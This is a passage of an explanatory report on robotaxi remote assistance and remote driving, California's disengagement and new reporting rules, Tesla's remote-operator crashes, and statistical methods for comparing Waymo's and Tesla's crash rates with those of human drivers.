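The campus delivery vehicle is still Level 4, even though a human drove it home remotely, because it had already completed the fallback by parking itself. Remote driving is therefore compatible with Level 4 if it begins after the vehicle has completed the fallback.

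Tesla told Markey in a letter that remote driving could promptly move a car "in a compromising position". The system can be Level 4 if the car has already reached an acceptable stop and the remote driver only clears the road sooner. If Tesla's design relies on the remote driver to get the car out of danger, that driver is performing the fallback and the system is Level 3.

### From the car's question to the resumed trip

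Waymo has described the process in some detail. According to its letter to Markey, a request goes through these steps:

1. The car meets something ambiguous and sends a request. It may do this even when it could confidently proceed.
2. Software assigns the request to a free agent whom Waymo has certified for that type of question.
3. The agent reviews the situation and replies. An easy task is to check whether the cabin is empty or clean, and a harder one is to suggest a path around an obstacle.
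4. Meanwhile the car keeps driving itself. It settles the "vast majority" of its questions before the agent answers.
5. If a reply does arrive in time, the car checks it against current conditions and decides whether to use it.
6. The car carries on with its trip, and the agent returns to a pool to wait for a request from any other car.

Agents answer a car's request in "a matter of seconds" on average. In one case Waymo filmed, an agent suggested a route, but the car waited because a cyclist was about to ride into its path. Once the road was clear, the car reversed to make room, the agent suggested rejoining traffic, and the car did.

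May Mobility, another robotaxi company, uses its agents partly to approve manoeuvres that a car proposes but that may fall outside its pre-approved behaviour. The car must still validate each manoeuvre and can delay or reject it.

All seven companies assured Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. But the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey reported that, in at least one case, the NTSB found that a Waymo had illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. A car can use its sensors to check whether a cyclist is in a suggested path, but checking a remote assistant's answer is much harder when the car requested it because its software was uncertain.

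### Delay and lost connections

Delay matters most in remote driving because the pictures have to reach the driver and her commands have to travel back. Motional reported delays of 300 milliseconds from car to person and 80 milliseconds back. A car driven over such a link at 45 mph would travel 7.6 metres before the driver's response could take effect, even if she reacted instantly. At 10 mph, Tesla's limit for remote driving, it would travel only 1.7 metres, which makes the delay tolerable.

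The table gives what five other companies and Tesla told Markey's office in early 2026. The delays are one-way.

| Company | Can remote staff drive the vehicle? | Where they work | Delay in milliseconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | No, apart from the unused 2 mph tool | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | Median of 150 from the US and 250 from abroad |
| Tesla | Yes, at up to 10 mph | Austin and Palo Alto | Not disclosed |
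| Zoox | No | United States | 333 at worst |
| May Mobility | No | Ann Arbor, Michigan | Usually 100 to 140, 500 at worst |
| Nuro | No | United States | 200 |
| Aurora | No | Coppell, Texas, and Pittsburgh | Not disclosed |

When a remote assistant advises a car, the transmission delay is small compared with the seconds the assistant takes to look and reply. The larger risk is that the scene changes before the car acts. An assistant may approve a turn into a clear lane just before a cyclist enters it, so the car has to check again before it moves. Senator Edward J. Markey's office found no research or federal standard that identifies how much delay makes remote assistance dangerous.

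A lost connection also affects remote assistance and remote driving differently. If a car was waiting for advice, its own system is still driving. Waymo's cars can continue until they find a suitable place to pull over, and Aurora's trucks should leave the freeway safely if nobody answers. A car under remote control loses its driver when the link fails, so its own system must immediately stop it or take over. Tesla lets remote driving start only from a standstill, and its system checks the connection and the car's condition before it accepts a command.

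Markey's office took the plan to pull over as a sign that the cars depend on timely human help. They do need that help to finish the trip, but Level 4 requires a car to be able to pull over without it, and a car that couldn't would be much more worrying.

### How many people answer

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty to support a fleet that drove more than four million miles a week, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). That is about 340 miles for every hour an agent is on duty. If each request took an agent 30 seconds, the staff could handle one for roughly every three miles driven. This small number of agents could therefore support cars that request help very often.

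Only the companies know how often that is, and all seven refused to tell Markey. Waymo called the figures trade secrets and argued that the raw number of requests reveals little because the cars resolve most of them alone. That is a fair point about the raw number, but Waymo also did not disclose what proportion of sessions led to human input that changed the car's driving plan, which Markey had asked for as well.

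Cruise, the General Motors company that stopped running robotaxis after a serious crash in San Francisco in October 2023, was more open. In November 2023 it said that its cars received remote help every four to five miles, or 2 to 4 per cent of the time, and that it had one assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars. On those figures, an assistant would have been busy for 30 to 80 per cent of a shift. The figures are too old to be evidence about Waymo's cars today.

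According to Axios, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, revealed at a Senate hearing on 4 February 2026 that about half of the company's agents work in the Philippines. Waymo keeps the most complex tasks, such as responding to collisions, for a specialised team in the United States. Senator Markey objected that the agents abroad have local driving licences rather than American ones, and that their connections are slower. The slower connections add a tenth of a second, which matters little when a reply takes several seconds anyway. The licence matters more, because an assistant may have to interpret local rules, such as rules about school buses. Waymo says it trains its overseas agents in the rules of the roads where its cars drive, and retrains them every six months.

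Tesla did not tell Markey how many remote staff it has. It said they watch a queue of help requests and cannot connect to cars at will, because software assigns each connection. If this is true of everyone who works on the service remotely, Tesla's remote operators are not supervising moving cars.

China's guidelines set a minimum ratio of remote staff to cars, while Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving focuses on what the remote person must be able to do. The German law requires a *technical supervisor*, who can switch off the automated driving function remotely and approve manoeuvres that the car proposes when it cannot continue within the traffic rules. The supervisor need not watch the car continuously. The car must reject any manoeuvre that would endanger people, and must put itself in a minimal risk condition if the radio link fails. A fixed ratio is easier to inspect, but it does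 not account for how often a car requests help, so it can require too many staff or too few.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles reviews remote assistants based in the state and adds them to a company's permits, according to Nuro's reply to Markey.

### The San Francisco power cut

An average ratio also does not show what happens when many cars need help at once. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Waymo's cars stopped at junctions, some long enough to block traffic, and the company suspended its service.

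Waymo explained afterwards that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a request for a person to confirm their assessment of the situation. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. However, the outage caused a spike in these requests, and the resulting backlog left some cars waiting in the road.

Such a backlog can grow quickly. Suppose ten assistants each need 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 20 requests a minute. On a normal day, ten requests arrive each minute and hardly anyone waits. If a power cut quadruples this to 40 a minute, the queue grows by 20 every minute. After ten minutes, 200 cars are waiting, and the next car to request help will wait ten minutes for a reply.

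Waymo told Markey that it plans its staffing by city, time of day and expected mileage. Those forecasts work well when cars run into trouble independently of one another, but a power cut gives hundreds of them the same problem at once. Zoox told Markey that it monitors how busy its assistants are and can respond by bringing in more of them, moving work to another centre or reducing the number of available robotaxis. Taking cars out of service can be slow if they are already stuck.

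Waymo's main remedy was to change the software so that cars receive information about power outages and cross dark junctions more decisively. This reduces the number of requests to remote staff, which is probably a better solution than hiring enough people to handle the busiest day of the year. It also removes a human check that Waymo had introduced out of caution, so the software has to be reliable enough to handle dark junctions without it.

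### Tesla's crashes under remote control

Lambert (2026), in *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its 'Robotaxis,' data shows*, and Motorhead both count five crashes in the federal filings in which a remote human was driving a Tesla robotaxi. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a 'Robotaxi' in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) describes the first three:

- In July 2025 a car in Austin would not move forward, and the safety monitor asked for support. A remote operator took control, accelerated, turned left, mounted a kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph.
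- In January 2026 another monitor in Austin asked for help with navigation. The remote operator drove into a temporary construction barricade at 9 mph.
- In May 2026 a car in Houston had stopped on a dead-end street. As the operator tried to get it out, it went onto a grassy slope and hit a hidden tree stump at 2 mph.

Neither Austin car was carrying passengers, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. The Houston crash caused only minor damage.

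The evidence for human control comes from Tesla's written descriptions of the crashes, which the company kept confidential until May 2026. Motorhead reports that in two of the five filings, Tesla did not mark a remote operator in the driver-type field, so the operator appears only in the description. Tesla also reported its automated system as "verified engaged" in all five. Anyone who relied on those fields alone could blame the software for a human's mistake. NHTSA warns in its guide to the data, *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report*, that reports may be incomplete or unverified.

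Tesla's description of the Houston crash uses the title "remote assistance operator" for someone who was driving under J3016's definition, so the title does not reliably show what a person was doing.

Lambert gives too much weight to the fact that every remote takeover in the data ended in a collision. The data comes from crash reports, so a takeover that went well would not appear in it. Tesla doesn't publish how often its staff drive remotely, and five crashes in 50 takeovers would be far worse than five in 50,000.

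Motorhead found no case of a remote operator driving in the more than 2,700 crash reports that Waymo and Zoox have filed since 2021. This supports the companies' account that their remote staff only give advice, but it does not rule out that bad advice contributed to a crash.

The Tesla crashes also show a weakness of remote driving that has little to do with delay. The operator takes over a car already in difficulty, on a street she has not been watching. She sees only what the cameras show and can't feel the ground tilt. A low speed limit reduces the damage but doesn't help her see obstacles.

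Motorhead acknowledges that five such crashes do not prove that Tesla's system is below Level 4. In four of them, the car had stopped or could not proceed before the human took over, which is consistent with remote driving that starts after the fallback. The description of the fifth crash gives no reason for the takeover.

### Whether "driverless" is the wrong word

In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Koopman says that all robotaxis have remote drivers. He uses the term more broadly than J3016 does, to include people who influence what a car does without steering it. He thinks the real question is whether the car and its assistant are acceptably safe together.

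Waymo replies that its system does all the real-time driving, and that remote assistance isn't designed to help avoid collisions. The response time supports this, because a person who answers after several seconds can't stop a car from hitting a child who has just run into the road. Waymo also reported that TÜV SÜD, an outside testing and certification company, audited its programme in 2025, looked at whether the work was assistance or remote driving, and confirmed that it followed the industry's guidelines for assistance.

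The car does not make every safety-critical decision itself, though. Deciding whether to pass a stopped school bus affects children's safety, and in the case that the NTSB investigated, the car relied on a remote assistant's wrong answer. The assistant did not control the car, but the car might well have waited if she had answered correctly.

"Driverless" still accurately describes an ordinary Waymo ride because nobody is driving or standing ready to take over, though the car may need other kinds of help from people. A Tesla is not driverless while a remote operator is steering it, even if it is driverless for the rest of the trip.

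Koopman's point about the combination also affects how to read a company's safety record. Like a safety driver, a remote assistant can keep some of the software's errors out of the crash figures, because the car avoids them by asking for help. This is less misleading with a remote assistant, because the company plans to keep that help available when it carries passengers. The record stops being a good guide if the company later spreads the same staff over many more cars before the software has improved enough to need them less.

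## What autonomous miles and disengagements measure

Robotaxi companies often report progress in miles, but a mile driven with a safety driver is very different evidence from a mile driven with the front seats empty. The other common figure is the number of *disengagements*, which are switches from automated to human driving during a test because the system failed or the safety driver judged it necessary. For years California required companies to report both figures, and campaigners and journalists used them to rank the companies.

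### Four kinds of miles

| Kind of miles | Who is watching in the car | What the total can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer miles, such as those of Tesla owners using FSD (Supervised) | The owner | How much people use the feature, and how owner and software do together | How the software would do alone |
| Test miles with a safety driver | A trained employee | How much a company has tested, and where its software still needs help | How many takeovers prevented a crash |
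| Driverless miles without passengers | Nobody | How the software and its remote assistants cope with traffic | How the car handles boarding, drop-offs and passengers' requests |
| Driverless miles with paying riders | Nobody, apart from passengers | How the service does the job its maker designed it for | How it would do on other roads or in other weather |

Consumer miles are the easiest to collect but the hardest to interpret, because the owner corrects an unknown share of the software's mistakes and chooses when to switch it on. If she always drives manually through a confusing junction, the total leaves that junction out. The miles still help engineers, because a large fleet encounters rare situations, such as a sofa in the road, far more often than a few dozen test cars do.

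Driverless miles are stronger evidence than supervised miles, since nobody on board can prevent a crash, but many of them are driven without a passenger. Abdelhalim's *Millions of Trips, "Waymo" Empty Miles* analyses the reports that Waymo files with California's utilities regulator. From August 2023 to December 2025, Waymo's taxis drove 86 million miles in the state, with a passenger aboard for about 54 per cent of them. For the other 40 million miles, the cars were waiting for a request, moving to a better position or driving to a pick-up. In the first month of the service, only 36 per cent of the miles had a passenger.

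Waymo reports 271.3 million "rider-only" miles through June 2026. It defines these as miles without a human driver, so despite the name, the total includes miles with no passengers. If passengers were aboard for the same share of miles everywhere as in California, they were aboard for roughly 145 million. An empty car tests how the software handles cyclists just as well as a full one does.

Cumulative totals also combine miles driven by many versions of the software. When a company replaces its software, the old miles stay in the total, although they are weaker evidence about the new version.

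### California's definition of a disengagement

In the California Code of Regulations, *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defined a disengagement as switching off a test car's autonomous mode because the technology had failed or because the test driver had to take control immediately for safe operation. For a driverless car, it meant switching off the autonomous mode when the safety of the car, its occupants or the public required it.

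Every company with a testing permit had to file a report by 1 January each year, covering the 12 months to the end of November. For each disengagement, the report gave the type of road, whether a driver was on board, who or what initiated it, and the cause in plain language. The report also listed the miles each car drove each month.

Under this definition, a safety driver taking the wheel to go to lunch did not count as a disengagement. The company decided which other takeovers were required for safety. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* for replacing the rule described it more broadly than the regulation's own wording, as covering any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones.

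The reports also left out a great deal of driving. According to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026), they excluded driving on private roads, in other states and in simulation, as well as driving by systems below Level 3 and by services with a deployment permit, which a company needs before it can charge for driverless rides.

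These exclusions leave out Tesla's Level 2 taxis in the Bay Area, which drive on the same streets as Waymo's test cars. According to Reuters' *Musk touts California robotaxis but Tesla does nothing to get permits* (2026), Tesla reported no autonomous test miles in California in 2025, for the sixth year in a row, and only 562 since 2016. Waymo reported more than 13 million test miles between 2014 and 2023, the year it received approval to charge for driverless rides.

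### The figures for December 2024 to November 2025

Companies drove more than 9 million test miles in California in the latest reporting year (1 December 2024 to 30 November 2025). Of these, 4.192 million were driverless, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a hearing. That leaves about 4.8 million with a safety driver.

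The company figures in the table come from *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*, a press release by the campaign group Consumer Watchdog.

| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

The three companies' totals almost certainly include only miles driven with a safety driver. They add up to 4.7 million, which nearly matches the statewide figure for tests with a safety driver. If they also included the 4.192 million driverless miles, the sum would be much higher. The Assembly's paper gives the driverless miles as a single total for all companies, and six companies had received permits for such tests.

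A year earlier, companies drove 3,945,171 test miles with a safety driver and 552,895 without one, according to the California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2025). Driverless test miles grew more than sevenfold in a year, while test miles with a safety driver grew by about a fifth.

The overall total had been over 9 million the year before that, so it halved and then doubled. These changes are a poor guide to how much automated driving took place, because Cruise had stopped running robotaxis by the start of the low year, and Waymo's growing taxi business held a deployment permit, so its trips didn't count as tests. Our World in Data's *Track driverless taxi usage in California* puts the distance passengers travelled in the state's driverless taxis at nearly five million miles a month by September 2025. At that rate, two months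 of passenger travel exceed a year of testing by all companies combined.

### Why miles per disengagement misleads

Nuro's cars averaged 646 miles between disengagements. Consumer Watchdog used the figures to argue that Nuro was unfit to supply Uber's robotaxis, because its cars were "unable to go 700 miles without human intervention". But if the disengagements came at random, about one in three of the stretches between them was longer than 700 miles. More importantly, the ranking compares companies that were not measuring the same thing. The DMV warns that the reports "are not designed for comparative analysis across companies".

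Companies differ in what they count as a disengagement. The Robot Report noted that each company set its own definition for the 2023 figures. Robohub's *California publishes robocar intervention reports* describes how Google, whose project became Waymo, replayed disengagements in a simulator to see what would have happened if the driver had not taken over. This is a sensible engineering practice, but if a company leaves out every takeover that appears unnecessary in simulation, outsiders have to trust the simulator's accuracy as well as the company's reporting.

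Caution also makes the disengagement rate worse. According to Robohub, companies typically tell safety drivers to take over if they have any doubt, and the threshold for doubt varies among drivers and companies.

Suppose two companies each test for 100,000 miles on the same streets. One tells its safety drivers to take over whenever they are unsure, while the other tells its drivers to wait until they are certain the car is making a mistake.

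| | Cautious company | Bold company |
|---|---|---|
| Software errors that would cause a crash without a takeover | 5 | 20 |
| Errors the safety drivers catch | 5 | 19 |
| Takeovers that turn out to be unnecessary | 95 | 6 |
| Disengagements reported | 100 | 25 |
| Miles per disengagement | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Crashes | 0 | 1 |

The bold company reports four times as many miles per disengagement as the cautious one, although its software makes four times as many dangerous errors and one of its cars crashed. The cautious company could raise its figure to 20,000 miles without changing how its cars drive, by deciding afterwards that safety had not required the 95 unnecessary takeovers and leaving them out of the count.

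Routes can change the result just as much. If a car needs a takeover every 500 miles downtown and every 10,000 miles on the freeway, a company that splits 100,000 miles equally between the two reports 105 disengagements, or one every 952 miles. If it drives 90 per cent of the miles on the freeway, it reports 29, or one every 3,448 miles. A company may have a good reason to test mostly on freeways, such as developing driverless trucks. But one that wants a better number can pick easier roads, or do its hardest tests in Nevada, where California's rule doesn't apply.

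Small counts add some noise. Zoox reported only 20 disengagements, and ten more would have cut its average from about 60,700 miles per disengagement to about 40,500.

### Trends within one company

The metric can arguably still show whether one company is improving, because most of these objections disappear if the company keeps the same counting rule, instructions to drivers and routes. Waymo has used it this way, in a blog post reporting an improvement from 5,600 to 11,000 miles per disengagement. Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us* (2019), which calls disengagements a "messy statistic", links to the post.

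Zoox's record supports the defence. In 2020 it had one disengagement every 1,627 miles, according to The Robot Report, and by 2025 the distance between disengagements had grown about 37-fold. A change in what Zoox counted as a disengagement could explain part of this increase, but probably not most of it. Zoox also opened its driverless service to the public in 2025, which suggests that the software itself had improved.

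Waymo's later figures are much harder to read as a trend. In 2020 it had 21 disengagements in just under 629,000 miles, or one every 30,000 miles. In 2021, when it was expanding in San Francisco, it had 292, which techyes gives as 0.126 per 1,000 miles, or about one every 7,900 miles. In 2025 it had one every 19,234 miles. Read as a measure of quality, these figures would make Waymo's software worse in 2025 than in 2020, even though Waymo had only just opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and was running a driverless service in several large cities by the end of 2025.

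When a successful company's miles per disengagement level off or fall, the most likely explanation is that its remaining tests have become harder. Once the software drives well in an area, the company removes the safety drivers and applies for a deployment permit, and those miles no longer appear in the disengagement reports. The safety drivers move on to whatever is still difficult, such as a new city, a new vehicle or snow. The trend is most informative early in a programme, before the easier miles leave the reports.

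Nuro's miles per disengagement fell from 2,044 in 2024 to 646 in 2025. Its software may have got worse, but harder streets, a new vehicle or stricter instructions to drivers could also have caused the drop. Nuro could settle the question by publishing results for successive software versions on the same routes.

### What replaced disengagement reports

California's new rules took effect on 28 April 2026 and ended disengagement reporting, so the year to November 2025 is the last full year in the series. In its statement of reasons, the DMV wrote that the old reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights".

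The table follows the final text of the California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* and *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*. The start dates come from the department's memo to companies, *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026).

| What the company reports | Which companies | How often | When the duty starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions, in the federal format | All permit holders | By the federal deadlines | 28 April 2026 |
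| Police notices of traffic violations | All permit holders | Within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer asks for priority | 1 July 2026 |
| System failures that led a safety driver to take over | Those testing with a safety driver | Monthly | 26 August 2026 |
| Immobilised cars | Those testing without a safety driver | Monthly | 26 August 2026 |
| Hard braking | All those testing | Monthly | 26 August 2026 |
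| Miles driven in autonomous mode | All those testing | Monthly | 26 August 2026 |
| Miles driven in autonomous mode | All deployed services | Quarterly | First report due by 30 September 2026 |
| Immobilised cars | Deployed services at Levels 4 and 5 | Quarterly | First report due by 30 September 2026 |
| System failures that led a fallback-ready user to take over | Deployed features at Level 3 | Quarterly | First report due by 30 September 2026 |

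The report on system failures is the closest replacement for the disengagement report. A *system failure* here is a malfunction, in the automated driving system (ADS) or elsewhere in the vehicle, that stops the ADS from reliably doing its part of the driving. A test company must report every takeover in response to such a failure, and can no longer leave some out based on what a simulator predicts would have happened. It also has no reason to discourage cautious takeovers, because the report excludes takeovers without a malfunction.

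The company still has to decide what counts as a malfunction. If a test car with working sensors misreads a closed lane as open and the safety driver brakes, the company might say that nothing malfunctioned and the software made a poor decision. The DMV's list of causes includes software issues, so the DMV presumably expects at least some such errors to count. But the final text doesn't define when a poor decision becomes a malfunction.

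An *immobilisation* is a stop in a live traffic lane by a driverless car that cannot continue, so that someone has to retrieve it or a human has to drive it, on the spot or remotely. Immobilisation reports provide useful information that disengagement reports didn't, particularly because companies must say how long the car was stopped and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle or stood on railway tracks. Read literally, the definition excludes a car that blocks a junction for ten minutes and then drives off by itself. Waymo's cars eventually completed their trips during the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, according to the California State Assembly, so many of their stops might not have qualified. The reporting rules make this slightly less clear, since they list a remote assistant's command among the ways of moving an immobilised car.

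The braking report requires the least judgement. A company must file one whenever its system brakes at more than 5 metres per second squared, about half the acceleration of gravity, for at least half a second and slows the car by at least 3 metres per second (about 7 mph). The company must also state what the system identified as the reason for braking, and one of the options is "no recognized object". An unusually high number of reports with that answer would suggest that the software is braking for things that aren't there, which is dangerous for anyone following close behind.

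The braking rule applies only on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or more, which excludes many city streets, and it doesn't apply to deployed services. When a taxi in Waymo's driverless fleet, the largest in the state, brakes hard with a paying rider aboard, the stop therefore goes unreported unless it ends in a collision.

The DMV now collects mileage from deployed services as well as tests, so officials can compare the number of stuck taxis with the distance the fleet has driven. Under the old rules, officials received neither figure for deployed services.

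The changeover also seems to leave a gap in the record. The next annual report would have covered takeovers from December 2025 onwards, but companies no longer have to file it, and the monthly reports began only in late August 2026. California may never get any count of takeovers for the nearly nine months in between.

### Tesla's million miles

Tesla reported a total of more than 380,000 unsupervised miles on a call with investors on 22 July 2026, and more than a million on 3 September. Tesla uses "unsupervised" to mean that no safety monitor was in the car.

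The increase is plausible. It comes to about 620,000 miles in 43 days, or 14,400 a day. If each car drove about 190 miles a day, as Waymo's did in February, Tesla would have needed about 75 cars. Robotaxi Tracker's August counts for Austin, Dallas and Houston add up to a few more than that, so Tesla seems to have had enough.

Tesla owners have driven billions of miles with FSD (Supervised). The million unsupervised miles are less than a thousandth of that, but they are better evidence about a driverless taxi because there was no driver to correct the car. A combined total would not show how many of the miles were unsupervised.

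Tesla's unsupervised mileage is about 1/270 of Waymo's. The figure is hard to interpret because, as James notes, Tesla has not broken it down by city or released detailed safety or disengagement data for these operations. A mile on a quiet street in the first Houston zone counts the same as one in the centre of Austin, and Tesla's totals don't separate miles with passengers from empty ones.

On the July call, Tesla's AI chief also said that the 380,000 miles had included "zero notable incidents", according to Compton. "Notable" has no standard meaning in road safety. A notable incident could be any contact with another object, only a crash that injured someone, or only a crash that Tesla considered its car's fault. It is also unclear whether the term covers events without contact, such as running a red light, stopping on a level crossing or forcing a cyclist to swerve.

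Remote driving makes the phrase even harder to define, as in the May crash in Houston, when a remote operator hit a tree stump. If no monitor was on board, Tesla might have left the crash out because it did little damage or because a human was driving. The second reason would be fair if the count covered only the software's errors, but not if it covered everything that went wrong in the service.

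A claim of zero incidents is only useful if the company says in advance what counts as an incident. California's braking rule defines one with three numbers, and the state requires companies to report stuck cars and traffic violations as well as crashes. Tesla drove all its unsupervised miles in other states, where it does not have to file those reports.

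## What crash records can show about safety

A crash record can show that a fleet is safer than human drivers only for events that happen often enough to compare their rates. Waymo has driven far enough to compare injuries but not yet deaths. Tesla's driverless fleet has driven too little, and the public figures for its mileage are too rough, for a firm answer on either.

### How many miles a clean record needs

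Suppose a company's cars drive n miles without a particular event, such as a death. If the true rate is r events per mile and every mile carries the same small risk, the chance of a clean record is (1 − r)^n, which is almost exactly e^(−rn). The 95% upper limit is the rate at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

e^(−rn) = 0.05, so rn = ln 20 ≈ 3, and r ≈ 3/n

A million miles without an event rules out rates above about three per million miles. Tesla claimed "zero notable incidents" in its first 380,000 unsupervised miles. Even if that claim is accurate, the true rate could be almost eight notable incidents per million miles, about twice the rate at which human drivers have injury crashes in Waymo's cities.

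Comparing death rates takes far more miles because deaths are so rare. In 2013, the US rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated that autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that their rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

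The answer has barely changed since. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026) gives a 2025 rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, which makes the answer 272 million miles. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* estimates a rate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026, which would make it 294 million miles. The full-year rate is better to use because deaths per mile tend to be lower in the first half of a year. The rate also varies by source. The National Safety Council's *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026* puts it at 1.12 for the same six months.

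A single death raises the requirement a good deal. The next table uses the 2025 rate.

| Deaths in the record | Miles needed to show a rate below the US average |
|---|---|
| 0 | 272 million |
| 1 | 431 million |
| 2 | 572 million |
| 3 | 705 million |

Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far cars would have to drive to show that they were better than people. If h is the human rate and a is the cars' true rate, a test with 95 per cent confidence and an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference needs this many miles:

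n = a × (2.487 ÷ (h − a))²

For cars that are 20 per cent safer, the test would have to cover more than 11 billion miles. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), a paper from SAE, argues that such models use a bell-curve approximation that is inaccurate when crashes are few. The inaccuracy hardly matters at 20 per cent, because the test would involve about 99 deaths, but it matters a lot for a much safer fleet. For cars that are 80 per cent safer, the formula gives 176 million miles, which is too short a test to settle the question because the cars would cause less than half a death on average over that distance. An exact calculation gives about 572 million miles.

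For injuries, Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet would need to drive only 161 million miles to detect a 20 per cent improvement on the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles. Waymo had driven more than that by the end of 2025.

### How Waymo compares its cars with people

Waymo's researchers have published their comparisons in peer-reviewed journals, first at 7.1 million driverless miles and then at 56.7 million. The company's online data hub applies the same method to newer figures. As Waymo describes it, the method works like this:

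1. Take Waymo's crashes from its reports to the federal government, whoever was at fault. Leave out those in which nothing touched the Waymo or it was legally parked, since police data do not count such vehicles either.
2. Take human crashes from police records in the same counties, and the miles that people drove there. Keep only passenger vehicles, and exclude freeways.
3. Give more weight to the human crash rate in the districts where Waymo drives most. Dense districts usually have more crashes per mile.
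4. Sort the crashes by outcome: any reported injury, an airbag going off, or a serious injury or death.
5. Raise the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Waymo makes no such correction for the other outcomes.

The method counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes because a collision between two human drivers adds two vehicles to the human total. In 2022, the US had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, involving 3.3 vehicles. Comparing Waymo's crashed-vehicle rate with the 1.9 figure would overstate its crash rate relative to human drivers by about 70%.

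The results cover 271.3 million miles up to June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The counts below are calculated from the percentages and differences Waymo publishes, and the intervals do not include uncertainty in the human rate.

| Outcome | Crashes expected of human drivers | Waymo's crashes | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
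| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

These intervals account only for chance, not for errors in the human benchmark, which are the bigger worry with this many miles. For example, without the correction for unreported injuries, the human total falls by 32 per cent and Waymo's reduction in injury crashes shrinks from 82 to 74 per cent.

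San Francisco's benchmark for human drivers is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, against 1.95 in Phoenix, so the city accounts for more than half of the 1,024 expected crashes. A large error in that benchmark would make the overall result wrong, but the other four cities alone still show a reduction of about 73 per cent.

The size of the benefit depends on the type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, while human drivers would have had 404. For rear-end injury crashes, the figures were 88 and 169. Rear-end crashes now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, and even a carefully driven car has limited ability to avoid being hit from behind.

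### Insurance claims and an outside count

Liability claims are a useful check because they depend on who had to pay, not on whether anyone called the police. Swiss Re, which insures insurers, worked with Waymo on two studies of such claims. The first, covering 3.8 million miles, found 76 per cent fewer property damage claims than for human drivers and no injury claims.

The second covered 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that it found 88 per cent fewer property claims and 92 per cent fewer injury claims. Compared with drivers of the newest cars, which have better safety equipment, the reductions were 86 and 90 per cent. Modern brakes and sensors in human-driven cars would therefore close little of the gap with Waymo.

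The best independent evidence comes from IIHS, the insurers' research body. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) reviewed federal crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024. For each crash, they judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, ignoring the vehicle's expensive sensors and company branding. At least two of the three had to agree, and they settled the remaining cases by discussion. Of 736 crashes on public roads with the automation engaged, 22 per cent met that standard or might have.

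The comparison with human drivers used only Waymo's data because no other company had published enough mileage. Collision Repair Mag reports 64 police-reportable crashes in almost 50 million driverless miles, compared with 900,509 in about 222 billion miles of human driving. Waymo's rate was 1.3 crashes per million miles, 68 per cent lower than the human rate of 4.1. The 95 per cent confidence interval for this reduction, again treating the human rate as exact, is about 60 to 76 per cent.

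IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) puts the reduction in injury crashes at 81 per cent, almost the same as Waymo's own figure. Waymo's overall crash rate was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, where Waymo claims 90 per cent fewer injury crashes. Part of the gap between the two San Francisco figures arises because the first covers all crashes and the second only those with injuries. IIHS also used one human crash rate for each whole urban area, while Waymo adjusts for the districts its cars drive in, which probably explains some of the rest.

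In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 4 per cent higher than that of human drivers. Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles there, and human drivers would have had roughly two such crashes over that distance, so the Austin result is almost no evidence either way.

### Objections to the Waymo results

Waymo's employees wrote most of these studies, and the company has a stake in the results. It publishes the identifier of every crash and the data for its benchmarks, so others can repeat the calculations. But Teoh and colleagues had to rely on Waymo for the mileage and crash descriptions. Waymo's data hub also lists IIHS's research chief under research partners.

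In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) examined which vehicle hit the other in the more severe rear-end crashes from 2021 to 2024. Human drivers hit another vehicle as often as they were hit, while driverless cars hit another vehicle about once for every eight times they were hit. Because this comparison doesn't use mileage, inflated mileage could not have produced the result, but the comparison also can't show how often the cars crash. Most of the data still come from Waymo.

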